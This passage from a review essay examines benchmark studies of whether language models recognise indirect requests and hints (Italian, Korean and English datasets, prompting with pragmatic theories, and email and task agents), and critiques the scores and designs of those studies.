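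GPT-4o was more confident than people that the speaker meant something beyond the words. This larger margin isn't necessarily an advantage, because an agent with that tendency would be more likely to act on a remark that wasn't meant as a request.

Orsini and Brunato also checked whether each model's scores rose and fell with people's from story to story. A correlation of 1 would mean that they did so perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. These are averages over the four interpretations:

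| Model | Formula, story favours indirect reading | Formula, story favours literal reading | Non-conventional remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

GPT-4o matched people better on the non-conventional remarks than on the formulas, probably because people gave nearly every formula a high score for the indirect reading, which left little variation for a model to match. Llama's 0.14 on the non-conventional remarks is more informative, because it shows that Llama's scores were almost unrelated to people's.

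These results are only indirect evidence about requests. Most of the formulas are requests, but the non-conventional remarks combine speech acts in 26 ways. For example, when Margherita can't find her phone, Fausto asks whether she heard it ring in the kitchen, and his question serves as an answer, not a request. In the published example closest to a request, Fausto wants to buy a suit but doesn't trust his own taste, so he asks Margherita, "Are you at work tomorrow morning?" Every human rater gave the top score to the reading that he wants her to come along. GPT-4o gave that reading a 5, Gemini gave it a 4, and Llama gave it a 3. Llama gave a 5 to the reading that he only wants to know her schedule.

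The models are also old. Orsini and Brunato did not control the settings that determine how random a model's answers are, so repeating the study might produce somewhat different scores.

### When people don't choose the literal reading

Orsini and Brunato expected people to prefer the literal reading in INDIR-IT's literal-favouring stories, but people rated the two readings almost equally, at 3.60 and 3.58. In one of these stories, Margherita has a headache and Fausto asks her "Can you drive?" He may well want to know whether she is fit to drive, and want her to drive if she is. Lepore and Stone's formula for "can" requests combines a question and a preference in the same way.

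In another pair of stories, Fausto says "Perché non facciamo la pizza stasera?" ("Why don't we make pizza tonight?"). In the literal version, he had been sure that Margherita wanted to make pizza, so he could be asking why the plan has changed. People still took it as a suggestion, rating that reading 4.57 and the literal question 1.29, while Llama rated the suggestion 3 and the literal question 5. A test that counted the literal reading as correct here would have marked Llama right and the people wrong.

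Some stories did lead to different readings of the same sentence. "Si può sapere cosa stai facendo?" means roughly "May I know what you are doing?" People took it as a reproach when Margherita was about to put sugar in the pasta water, and as a question when Fausto had just smelled something good from the kitchen. Their score for the reproach fell from 4.71 in the first story to 1.00 in the second. All three models, including Llama, made the same switch. So even a small model can use context to choose between the readings of a formula, at least when the story makes the answer obvious.

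Orsini and Brunato see the high scores for indirect readings in literal stories as support for the direct access view. The scores don't establish that view, because the raters had time to consider both readings and the indirect reading was reasonable in several stories.

### Strong and mild hints

INDIR-IT doesn't separate strong hints from mild ones. READI, the benchmark in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, does. It has 45 questions in English and 57 in Korean. Each question has a computer-generated picture of a scene, a remark by someone in it, and four possible answers describing what that person is doing with the remark. In one Korean question, a passenger tells a driver, "I think that spot over there is empty." The correct answer is that the passenger is suggesting they park there. The other answers are that the passenger is stating that there's a space, scolding the driver for missing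 it, or telling someone to run over and claim it.

Three of the eight models tested are commercial: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and HyperCLOVA, which has special training in Korean. The other five are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the table includes two of them. Each score is the share of questions the model answered correctly, and guessing would give about 0.25.

| Model | English formulas | English strong hints | English mild hints | Korean formulas | Korean strong hints | Korean mild hints |
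|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| HyperCLOVA | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA (7B) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Average of all eight | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

In English, seven of the eight models did at least as well on strong hints as on formulas, and the eighth did only slightly worse. All eight did worse on mild hints, though Gemini 3 still answered most of them correctly. In Korean, the small models already did much worse on strong hints than on formulas, while the commercial models declined more gradually.

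Judging by the English scores, each level had 15 questions, so one question is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 answered 8 of the 15 mild hints correctly and Gemini 3 answered 13. With so few questions, the uncertainty range is about 30% to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 62% to 96% for Gemini 3, so the difference between them could be luck. GPT-5.2's fall from 15 correct answers on strong hints to 8 on mild ones is less likely to be luck, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. However, the two levels use different scenes, and the scenes for mild hints may be harder for reasons other than the strength of the hint.

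The Korean scores for formulas are the least reliable because only about five of the 57 Korean questions can be formulas, judging from the models' overall scores. The published average of 0.77 also doesn't match the average of the individual models' scores, which is 0.82.

*Read the Room, Read the Image* concludes that special training in Korean helps more as requests become more indirect. The evidence from the commercial models is weak, because HyperCLOVA, which has this training, scored 0.76 on Korean mild hints and the two multilingual models averaged 0.75. The errors suggest that models lacked some cultural knowledge, such as knowledge of Korean food customs. More often, though, a model missed the request by treating the remark as a description of the scene and ignoring clues such as a messy room or a worried face.

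Native speakers and linguists checked READI's questions, but no scores exist for people answering them without knowing the intended answers. This matters most for mild hints, which the study defines as requiring at least two steps of inference, so people may disagree about them too. Gemini 3 got 13 out of 15 right, which suggests that most of the English questions have an answer a hearer can find. We still don't know how many of GPT-5.2's seven mistakes a careful person would also make.

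### How much the pictures matter

READI's questions are meant to be impossible to answer without the picture. To check this, its designers shuffled the pictures so that each remark came with an unrelated scene. On the English questions, GPT-5.2's score fell only from 0.82 to 0.73, and Gemini 3's fell from 0.93 to 0.80. On the Korean questions, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65, and Gemini 3's fell from 0.88 to 0.81.

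The study treats these falls as evidence that models use the pictures, and they do seem to use them somewhat. But GPT-5.2 still answered 33 of the 45 English questions correctly when given the wrong picture, while guessing would give about 11. Most of the questions must therefore be answerable from the remark and the four options. For example, one of the English formulas is "Do you think I could borrow your notes from yesterday's class?", and no picture is needed to see that the speaker wants to borrow the notes. Models might do even better with no picture, since a wrong one can mislead them, but the study didn't test this.

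The published results don't show which questions the models stopped answering correctly when the pictures changed. With the right pictures, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 29 questions on formulas and strong hints, and 8 of the 15 on mild hints. If the four correct answers it lost were all on mild hints, its score on those would have fallen to 4 out of 15, about what guessing gives. In that case, READI could be a fair test of whether models use context for mild hints, even though it is a poor one for the other two levels.

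*VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) made the pictures matter more. In its 1,677 questions, someone looking at a scene makes a remark to a person in it, and the remark may not mention either the wanted action or the main object. GPT-4o drafted sarcastic, humorous and idiomatic versions of each remark, and human annotators picked the best and discarded the poor ones.

GPT-4o chose the right interpretation from the words alone 46% of the time for film scenes and 48% for scenes from everyday life. Adding the pictures raised these scores to 65% and 64%. Several smaller models did worse than chance without the pictures. This can happen when a wrong answer is more attractive than the right one, and every question included a literal reading of the remark among its options.

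People scored 94% on a sample of 400 questions, compared with 62% for GPT-4o and 72% for the best model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters. So people can understand hints that leave out both the action and the object when they can see the situation, but models of that period often failed to understand them. GPT-4o chose the literal reading 63 times, compared with 4 times for people. But it also chose an answer based on a different scene 61 times, and it did better overall with a short caption than with the picture, so part of its difficulty was in recognising the scene rather than in interpreting the remark.

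The remarks in *VAGUE* may also be harder to interpret than ordinary hints. When someone jokes about a badly parked car, the driver has to work out both the joke and the request, whereas someone who hears "It's getting late" only has to work out the request.

### Which hints are hard

How much worse models do on hints than on formulas, if at all, varies by model and language. The larger models have little trouble with strong hints. GPT-4o favoured the indirect reading of Italian non-conventional remarks more than people did, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 recognised every strong hint in English. The difference between formulas and hints matters more for small models. Qwen3 did equally well on both in English, but in Korean it scored 1.00 on formulas and 0.48 on strong hints. Llama's failures were in Italian. These models may have been trained on fewer Korean and Italian conversations.

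Mild hints are harder than strong ones for every model in READI, as one would expect if models learn which remarks usually lead to which actions. A model can often find the right option for a strong hint by association, but a mild hint such as "I left my glasses in the office" requires a chain of inferences, and any wrong step gives a wrong answer.

How much a remark reveals about the request therefore seems to predict a model's mistakes better than whether its wording is conventional. A test with only two categories can miss this, because its results for hints will depend on how many of them are mild. Finer scales are possible. For its tests of email agents, *Lost in the Request* lists at least eleven ways to phrase a question indirectly, from wondering whether the reader knows the answer to merely pointing out that the email leaves something unclear.

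### Adding a theory to the prompt

A model might do badly on hints because it can't make the inference, or because it does so only when the prompt encourages it. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested the second possibility with Hu and colleagues' items. They added a summary of one of two theories to the prompt and told the model to reason accordingly. One was Grice's principle of cooperation, with the rules of conversation he derived from it. The other was relevance theory, which holds that hearers look for an interpretation that is worth the effort of reaching it.

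The test had 100 questions on indirect speech, which appear to be Hu and colleagues' 20 items, each presented with its answer options in five different orders. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Answer only | "Think step by step" | Grice's theory | Relevance theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| phi-4 (14B) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
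| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o had little room to improve, and its gain of two to four questions could be due to chance. Most of the smaller models gained more. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 0.78 to 0.90 with Grice's theory, so some of its earlier mistakes were not due to a lack of ability. Llama 3.1 gained nothing from either theory. Telling a model to think step by step, without saying how, made little difference or made results worse.

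Naming a theory without explaining it worked almost as well on indirect speech. GPT-4o scored the same 0.95 and 0.97, and the smaller Qwen2.5 scored 0.90 and 0.88. The theories may therefore have helped simply by prompting the models to look for a hidden meaning, rather than through their content.

Sato and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by using theories unrelated to the task and others they had invented. Under one invented theory, any remark made within 50 centimetres of the hearer is a command, and a hearer more than three metres away need not respond. They published results for these prompts only as totals that also include irony, metaphor, white lies and evasive answers. On those totals, GPT-4o scored 0.84 when it gave only an answer and 0.94 when the prompt fully explained Grice's theory. It scored 0.90 when the prompt gave only the name of the invented distance theory,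 and also when it gave only Grice's name. A full explanation of a real theory therefore improves the score further, but part of the gain may come from naming any theory of interpretation.

Even the full explanation may work partly by showing the model what kind of answer the tester wants. Every one of these questions has a non-literal answer, so a prompt that makes the model look harder for one can only help its score. In real use, the same prompt might lead an assistant to find requests in remarks that contain none.

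*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) describes a more extreme effect, though with a different kind of implied meaning. It uses sentences whose roundabout wording suggests that something unusual happened. If Larry "caused the car to stop", he probably didn't just press the brake. When asked directly what followed from such sentences, Gemini Flash-Lite answered "neutral" to all 188 questions and got every one wrong. Step-by-step reasoning raised its score to 41. When the prompt explained the principle, the model got all 188 right. A model can therefore score zero because it took the question as one about strict logic, even if it can draw the inference.

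### Telling the model what the user wants

Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages for *Implicature in Interaction* and told models what type of intention lay behind each one. Some messages implied a need for information, some implied a need for advice or help, and others mainly expressed a feeling. A message implying a need for advice or help might be "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing".

Fifty-one people and five models first sorted the messages. GPT-4o matched the most common human answer on 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 on 22, and GPT-3.5 on 10, which is no better than guessing. People didn't always agree with each other. About 72% gave the most common answer for a typical message, but only 43% did for one message.

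In the main experiment, models replied to each message with or without a short definition of its type in the prompt. Eighty-four people then rated the replies from 1 to 5. Including the definition improved the ratings overall. For messages that implied a need for help, it raised relevance by 0.25 points and quality by 0.40.

The prompt had already supplied part of the interpretation, so this is evidence about how well models reply, not how well they recognise intentions. It does give a rough idea of how much chat replies would improve if models recognised intentions better. The gain was modest, perhaps because a model that misses the intention behind "My laptop is slow" will often still write something useful about laptops. An agent that misses it is less likely to help by chance, since it either runs the repair tool or doesn't.

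In a follow-up, 29 people compared ten pairs of replies side by side and preferred the ones written with the definition 67.6% of the time. The preference would probably have been smaller for typical pairs, because Hota and Jokinen drew these ten from cases in which the earlier ratings had differed by more than two points.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Many current models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. This could help them interpret mild hints, which takes several steps, but it could also lead them to abandon the implied meaning for the literal one.

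*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) finds both effects in tests of implied meanings other than requests. Someone who says "Some of the guests have left" usually implies that not all of them have. On one test of such sentences, reasoning lowered the rate at which models recognised the implication from 100% to 65%. But the test also includes sentences whose context cancels the implication, and there reasoning raised the rate of correct answers from 46% to 94%. Without reasoning, the models often found implications that weren't there. Reasoning corrected many of these errors but made the models miss some real implications. Similarly, an assistant can mistake fewer remarks for requests if it accepts missing more real requests.

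Reasoning improved models' accuracy on LUDWIG, a set of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. Like hints, these answers depend on context, since "I have to work" means "no" only as a reply to something like an invitation. Longer reasoning may therefore help with hints too, but this has not been tested on requests. Some recent tests would make that difficult to check. *DRInQ* (2026), for example, examines what questions convey in different contexts but puts requests for action in the same category as questions that seek information.

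*Entertain, then Cancel* also shows how a better score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on yes-or-no questions about implied meanings when it reasoned before answering, but much of the improvement came from a general tendency to say "yes". It also said "yes" more often when the testers left out the sentence to be interpreted, and it did worse when they reversed the question so that "no" was correct. Claude Opus 4.8 improved slightly on both versions of the question, which is better evidence of a real change. READI has no such check, because every remark in it is a request.

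## When the same words are not a request

A model that treats every remark as a request would do well on a test like *Read the Room, Read the Image*, in which every remark is one. It would avoid the "literal traps", the wrong options that give only the surface meaning of the remark. But it would also misread a user who was only chatting about the weather.

A test that uses each sentence both with and without a request exposes the habit. Suppose a model finds a request in a share *h* of the situations that contain one and a share *f* of those that don't. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model's accuracy is

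½*h* + ½(1 − *f*)

A model that ignores the situation treats both uses of a sentence alike, so *h* equals *f* and its accuracy is 50%. This is true whether it labels every sentence a request, labels none of them requests, or guesses at random.

### Building the pairs

*Developing a Corpus of Indirect Speech Act Schemas* (Roque, Tsuetaki and colleagues, 2020) develops this method for indirect speech acts. The idea comes from Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Both adjectives go equally well with both nouns, so a program can't find the answer by checking which words usually occur together.

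Roque and colleagues keep the whole sentence the same and change the situation. A doctor who asks "Can you run?" in her office, while taking notes on a leg injury, wants to know what the patient can do. If she asks it beside a treadmill, after establishing that running is safe, she wants the patient to start running. For each situation, the test writer records the speaker's and hearer's roles, the place, the task, the objects present and what has already happened. The sentence must be a request or some other indirect act in at least one situation and literal in at least one other. The system being tested sees one situation at a time.

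In recorded conversation, the same words are rarely used both as a literal statement or question and as an indirect request. In *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues searched more than 15,000 utterances by people working on tasks together and found only 20 pairs in which the same or nearly the same words were used literally in one case and indirectly in the other. Perhaps people tend to use a given wording in only one of the two ways. If so, a model could handle most conversations by always interpreting a given wording the same way, and test writers have to invent most of the literal uses, some of which will sound unnatural.

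### A formula and a hint

Searle's conditions concern what the speaker wants and what the hearer can do. Sarathy and colleagues add that the speaker must believe the hearer is willing and obliged to act. A formula used as a request differs from the same formula used otherwise in whether these conditions hold.

Suppose a customer asks a software company's chatbot "Can you open .pages files?" before buying a program. (Apple's word processor saves documents in this format.) She has no file to open now and doesn't yet know whether the program can open one, so "Yes" is a complete answer. Another user attaches a .pages file and types the same words. She probably wants to see what is in it, so a bare "Yes" would miss the request. She may not know whether the program can open it either, but the assistant can respond to both the question and the request by opening the file or saying that it can't.

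*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo et al., 2025) uses the hint "It's nice outside" in two stories. In one, Younghee is getting ready to go out and asks her husband, Cheolsu, about the weather, and he answers with those words. In the other, the couple finally has a relaxed weekend, Cheolsu has been lying on the sofa, and Younghee says them to him.

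Cheolsu was answering a question, which fully explains why he spoke. Nobody asked Younghee about the weather, so her husband has to look for another reason for her remark. Most likely, she wants him to get up and go out. This reading is less certain than the request in the .pages example, because she could simply be pleased about the sunshine. Even if she is making a suggestion, he doesn't know whether she means to come with him.

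The two pairs test a model for opposite errors. A hearer takes the formula as a request unless there is a reason to take it as a literal question, but needs a reason to take the hint as more than a statement. A model that relied on how each sentence is usually used would mistake literal questions for requests and miss the requests made by hints.

### Korean statements with two uses

Koo and colleagues wrote 120 pairs of stories. In one story of each pair, a speaker uses a statement to inform. In the other, the speaker uses the same statement to get the hearer to do something (40 pairs), to make a promise (40) or to express a feeling (40). In one story of the last kind, a guest tastes the host's cooking and says "Cheolsu is a chef", although Cheolsu isn't one.

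The model reads a story and chooses among four kinds of act, such as "suggesting" and "providing information". One wrong option is always the correct answer for the other story. This tests only whether the model recognizes the kind of act, because a model can choose "suggesting" without working out what Younghee is suggesting.

Twelve models from 2023 and 2024 took the test three times each, and 52 Koreans aged 20 to 30 took it once each. The people scored 77.64% overall, where guessing would give 25%. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 71.94%, and GPT-4 scored 71.39%. The two models made quite different mistakes, as the separate scores show.

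| | Speaker only informs | Speaker does something else | Speaker wants the hearer to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 84.7 | 58.1 | – |
| Mistral Large | 83.6 | 55.6 | 37.5 |
| Solar (10.7B) | 84.4 | 45.6 | 32.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 87.5 | 45.8 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 81.4 | 47.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6 | 36.7 | 19.2 |

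The last column is part of the one before it and covers only the 40 directive statements. Koo and colleagues give no separate score for the informing versions of those 40, so the first column covers all 120 pairs. (The figure they print for GPT-4 in the directive group repeats another model's and doesn't fit GPT-4's total.)

GPT-4 usually recognised when a speaker was only giving information, but did much worse when the speaker meant something more. Claude 3 Opus was the only model that did better on indirect uses than on direct ones. The other eleven did better on direct uses, by an average of 31.6 percentage points. Some models scored no better than chance on the directive statements, but they weren't choosing at random, since most models' errors came mainly from confusing the direct and indirect readings.

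The best sign that a model used the context is that it got both halves of a pair right. These scores don't give the share of pairs where that happened, but the share can't be larger than the smaller of the two scores or less than their sum minus 100. For GPT-4 it must lie between 43% and 58%, for Claude 3 Opus between 44% and 69%, and for people between 55% and 75%. Claude 3 Opus may therefore have used the stories no better than GPT-4 did, and may just have been more inclined to find an indirect meaning.

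The answer key is also open to dispute. In one directive item, a restaurant worker tells customers waiting outside "It's sold out", and the keyed answer is that the worker is suggesting they go elsewhere. All 52 people and all 12 models chose "providing information". The key is probably wrong here, since every native speaker disagreed with it. The customers will leave because there is no food, whether or not anyone suggests it. By contrast, when a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and 10 of the 12 models recognised a request.

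Koo and colleagues conclude that a directive is harder to recognise in a statement of fact than in an opinion. This is plausible, but the two examples also differ in that the second speaker points at the machine she wants turned down. Removing the "sold out" item would raise people's directive score only to about 74% and Claude 3 Opus's to 65%, so that item doesn't explain the other models' low scores.

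Four of the models also explained the remarks in their own words, and human judges scored the explanations. Claude 3 Opus scored 90 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 scored 79, far above their multiple-choice results. But a model could earn a middling score by explaining the literal meaning and missing the intention. Claude 3 Opus also tended to list several possible intentions, which makes it easier to include the right one, whereas an agent usually has to choose one before it can act.

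### One question, many situations

*DRInQ*, a benchmark by Arai and Ren, extends the method to more than two situations. Arai and Ren chose 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. For each question, GPT-4o wrote situations in which someone could ask it for a given purpose, such as scolding or requesting, along with the speaker's implied comment. It could decline if no sensible situation existed.

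In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The right answer is "Please close the window." The other four options include an offer to turn on the heater, advice to put on a jacket, and a sincere question about whether the host is cold. Every wrong option would be reasonable in some other situation, so the wording of the question alone doesn't determine what the guest means.

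People then answered the items, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 on which at least four of five annotators agreed. The annotators' choice, and not GPT-4o's, became the correct answer. On a harder subset of 400, the scores were:

| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People | 0.88 |
| o3 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.45 |

The gap between people and models is real but probably smaller than it looks. The human score seems to come from the same annotators whose votes set the answers. If so, it could not have fallen below 0.80, because at least four in five of them agreed on every item. Arai and Ren also chose the hard items partly because people disagreed with GPT-4o's label, so any model that labels items much as GPT-4o does would do badly on them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

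Arai and Ren stress that models can write convincing situations for an implied meaning but often fail to recover the meaning from a situation. When GPT-4o had to make "Have you done your homework?" a scolding, it could write a scene in which a father sternly asks the question while his daughter plays a video game. Writing requires only one situation that fits a given meaning, while interpreting requires weighing several possible meanings, so the two tasks are probably not equally hard.

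GPT-4o's writing was also less successful than this contrast implies. On the hardest items, the annotators' choice matched the comment GPT-4o had intended only 27% of the time, compared with 94% on the rest. In a separate study, 16 people wrote situations for the same kinds of purposes. Raters found GPT-4o's situations more novel, but said the human ones led them to the intended comment more reliably. Some apparent failures of interpretation therefore occur because the situation was not written in a way that other people would understand as intended.

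The models' mistakes in DRInQ often came from over-interpreting a remark rather than taking it too literally. In one item, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish look, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request, but a model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologizing for not considering the child's love of music. The model read too much into the parent's expression and missed a request in one of the most conventional forms in English.

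In some prompts, Arai and Ren told models to hold back, for example by not drawing conclusions from a detail unless it clearly mattered to the question. In others, they asked for a charitable reading of the speaker or set out steps for reasoning from the question to the context. With these prompts, GPT-5 Nano's score on the full set rose from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini's from 71% to 81%, while larger models' scores hardly changed. So a small model can benefit from a warning against over-reading, much as others benefited from prompts encouraging them to look for hidden meanings. Which kind of prompt helps presumably depends on the kinds of error the test covers.

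DRInQ is a weaker test of false requests for two reasons. It groups requests for action with questions that seek information. Arai and Ren also discarded situations in which the implied comment was too close to the question's ordinary meaning, so the ordinary meaning should be right mainly where annotators overruled GPT-4o.

### Who knows that the handle is broken

Trott and Bergen showed that people take into account what each person in the situation knows when they interpret hints. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested whether a model does the same when it has to choose an action. They used Concordia, a framework in which a language model plays each character and narrates what happens around them.

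In one story a speaker says "Can you open the window?" and the window's handle is broken. Lombardi and Lenci varied who knew this and whether the characters had information about each other's knowledge:

| Condition | Speaker knows | Listener knows | Characters know what the other knows | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Say that the window won't open |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Try to open it |
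| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Say that the window won't open |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | As in condition 1 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Take it as a question: will the window open despite the handle? |

Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulations, 40 in each condition, in which GPT-4o mini chose the listener's action from four options. The material included requests, suggestions, refusals, threats and irony. Accuracy was low for all of these, with no clear pattern across conditions, and telling the characters what the others knew didn't reliably help. Lombardi and Lenci take this as evidence that apparent reasoning about beliefs in earlier studies may come from memorised patterns.

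You can't always tell from their expected answers how the listener understood the speaker. "It won't open, the handle's broken" works equally well as an answer to a sincere question and as a reply to a request, where it explains why the listener isn't complying. In condition 2, trying the window is also reasonable on both readings, because a listener who knows nothing about the handle can find out that way.

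Condition 5 is the most doubtful. If both people know that the handle is broken, the speaker could be asking whether the window will still open, or she could be asking the listener to try opening it with pliers. Lepore and Stone's analysis of "can" requests would allow her to mean both, and a listener who fetched the pliers would not have misunderstood her.

In the first three conditions, the listener also doesn't need to know what the speaker is thinking to respond correctly. He only has to mention the broken handle if he knows about it and try the window if he doesn't. If GPT-4o mini often failed even in these conditions, it may have had trouble using what its own character knows, or trouble with the simulation itself. This would be a practical problem for an agent, but it wouldn't show that the model can't reason about what a speaker believes.

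The result also comes from one small model, which Lombardi and Lenci ran in November 2024, and they acknowledge that it may not extend to other models. Each condition had only eight stories for each type of remark, so a single choice could change a score by 12.5 percentage points, and they report no human scores on the same choices. The experiment is more useful as a design than as a measurement of what models can do. A version for formulas would need responses that differ between the two readings, such as opening a working window and only saying that it opens.

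### Missed requests and false requests

Most of the evidence on hints suggests that models miss the request. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on implied meanings in Indian languages. When the models answered wrongly and one option was clearly the literal reading, they chose that option 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from random errors. In *PILAPS* (2026), which covers English and Chinese, literal answers were the most common error in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and language.

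Neither figure covers only requests, and both count questions on which the literal reading was wrong, so they can't show how often models infer a meaning the speaker didn't intend. The Korean pairs are better evidence because each statement appears with both its literal meaning and an implied one. Eleven of the twelve models did worse on these pairs when the speaker meant more than she said.

Claude 3 Opus was the exception, and GPT-4o's scores on the Italian hints and the errors in DRInQ also suggest that stronger models can read too much into an utterance. So when given hints, most models up to 2024 probably missed requests more often than they saw requests that weren't there, but this may not be true of the strongest current models. To find out, someone would have to test them on pairs like the one about the weather.

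Models seldom miss a request phrased in a conventional form such as "Can you…?", so when the words are meant literally, the more common error is probably to treat a question as a request. The evidence for this is weaker, since even people didn't favour the question reading in Orsini and Brunato's literal stories. Literal uses also seem to be uncommon, so a model that always treats "Can you…?" as a request will usually be right. The exceptions can still be harmful when the model is acting as an agent. A cautious user may ask "Can you delete these drafts?" to find out what permissions the agent has, and she will lose the drafts if it takes her question as a request.

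## Whether agents carry out indirect requests

When a user says "Carlos still doesn't have the latest email about the blog logo", an agent must first recognize this as a request, then find the email, look up Carlos's address and forward the message.

### From a remark to a finished task

Suppose a user tells an email agent, "Lena and Aisha haven't seen the last email about the team retreat." The agent has to get five things right, and each would be easier if the user had asked, "Can you forward the last email about the team retreat to Lena and Aisha?"

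1. Recognise the force. The user may want something done, or may only be explaining why two colleagues are confused.
2. Fix the content. She may want the agent to forward the email, send a summary, or remind the two to check their inboxes.
3. Choose the tool. Email agents often have separate tools for forwarding, replying and writing a new message. The word "forward" points straight to one of them, and the hint doesn't contain it.
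4. Fill in the arguments, which are the details a tool needs. A forwarding tool needs to know which email to send and to what address. The hint presents Lena and Aisha as people who missed something, and the agent has to turn them into recipients.
5. Finish every required call. If the tool accepts one recipient at a time, the agent has to use it twice.

The later steps can go wrong even when the request is plain. In *WorkBench*, Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a GPT-4 agent that was told to forward some emails to Fatima. It found the right email but sent it to an address it had made up. When told to cancel all future meetings with a colleague, the agent cancelled only some of them, because its calendar search returned at most five events at a time.

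An agent's chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of getting each step right, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If, for illustration, an agent succeeds at each of the five steps 98% of the time, it completes about 90% of tasks. If hints lower its success rate on the first two steps to 90%, it completes only about 76%. Modest losses in understanding can therefore greatly reduce the number of tasks completed.

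Direct requests can also require inference. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave agents simple requests with unstated requirements, such as respecting someone's privacy, which the agents could discover by exploring their environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Unlike hints, which leave the task itself unstated, these requests state the task but omit a limit on how to do it.

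### Filling in one detail

In *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests*, Mannekote, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested the fourth step almost on its own. They built their dataset, IndirectRequests, from schemas, which are short descriptions of what a service can do. A schema for a restaurant finder, for example, lists price range as a detail the user can specify, with the possible values "inexpensive", "moderate" and "expensive".

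GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a situation, a detail and a target value. They had to list some facts about the value, then write something a customer might say that implied the value without mentioning it. For "moderate", the customer might say they want a decent meal "without burning a hole in my pocket".

Mannekote and colleagues set three criteria for the results:

- Appropriateness: the sentence fits the situation. Asking for a sandwich doesn't fit when the customer is booking a bus ticket.
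- Unambiguity: the sentence implies the target value and no other. A wish for a "luxurious" plane seat fails, because it could mean several classes.
- World-understanding: this measures how much a hearer needs to know to make the connection. Crowdworkers estimated how likely an average six-year-old would be to make it.

The models produced 453 sentences. Nearly all were appropriate, so the crowdworkers judged only the other two criteria. Mannekote and colleagues then had four models identify the intended value in 330 of the sentences, and compared their accuracy with their accuracy on ordinary customer remarks from an existing dataset, where customers almost always name the value. *INDIRECTREQUESTS* (Mannekote, Nam and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found only about 500 exceptions among more than 10,000 remarks.

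| Model | Ordinary remarks | Indirect remarks |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (a small model trained for this task) | 51% | 13% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 79% | 61% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 94% | 84% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 96% | 69% |

All four models did worse on the indirect remarks, but model size doesn't explain how much worse. The largest model lost 27 points, while the 13-billion-parameter model lost only 10. One possible reason is that the prompt allowed models to answer "ambiguous". The dataset kept all 453 sentences, including any that the crowdworkers had found ambiguous, so a model that gave this answer may sometimes have been right. In a separate test, GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers 84% of the time about which value a sentence implied, if any.

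The drop is weak evidence about whether models recognise hints as requests, because it is often obvious that the user is requesting something. In "I usually watch Netflix on this device, can we play the song there?", for example, the user makes the request with an ordinary formula and hints only at which device she means. The models also chose from a list of values. The results do show that a small model can miss a detail even when it doesn't have to work out that the user wants something. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Mannekote and colleagues don't claim that their sentences would be difficult for the best models.

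### Rewriting whole tasks

Chen and colleagues tested all five steps together in *Lost in the Request*. They took tasks with known correct outcomes and changed only the wording of the requests. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote each request in ten styles, including direct, indirect, formal and casual. A rule-based program produced versions in four varieties of English, including Indian and Nigerian English.

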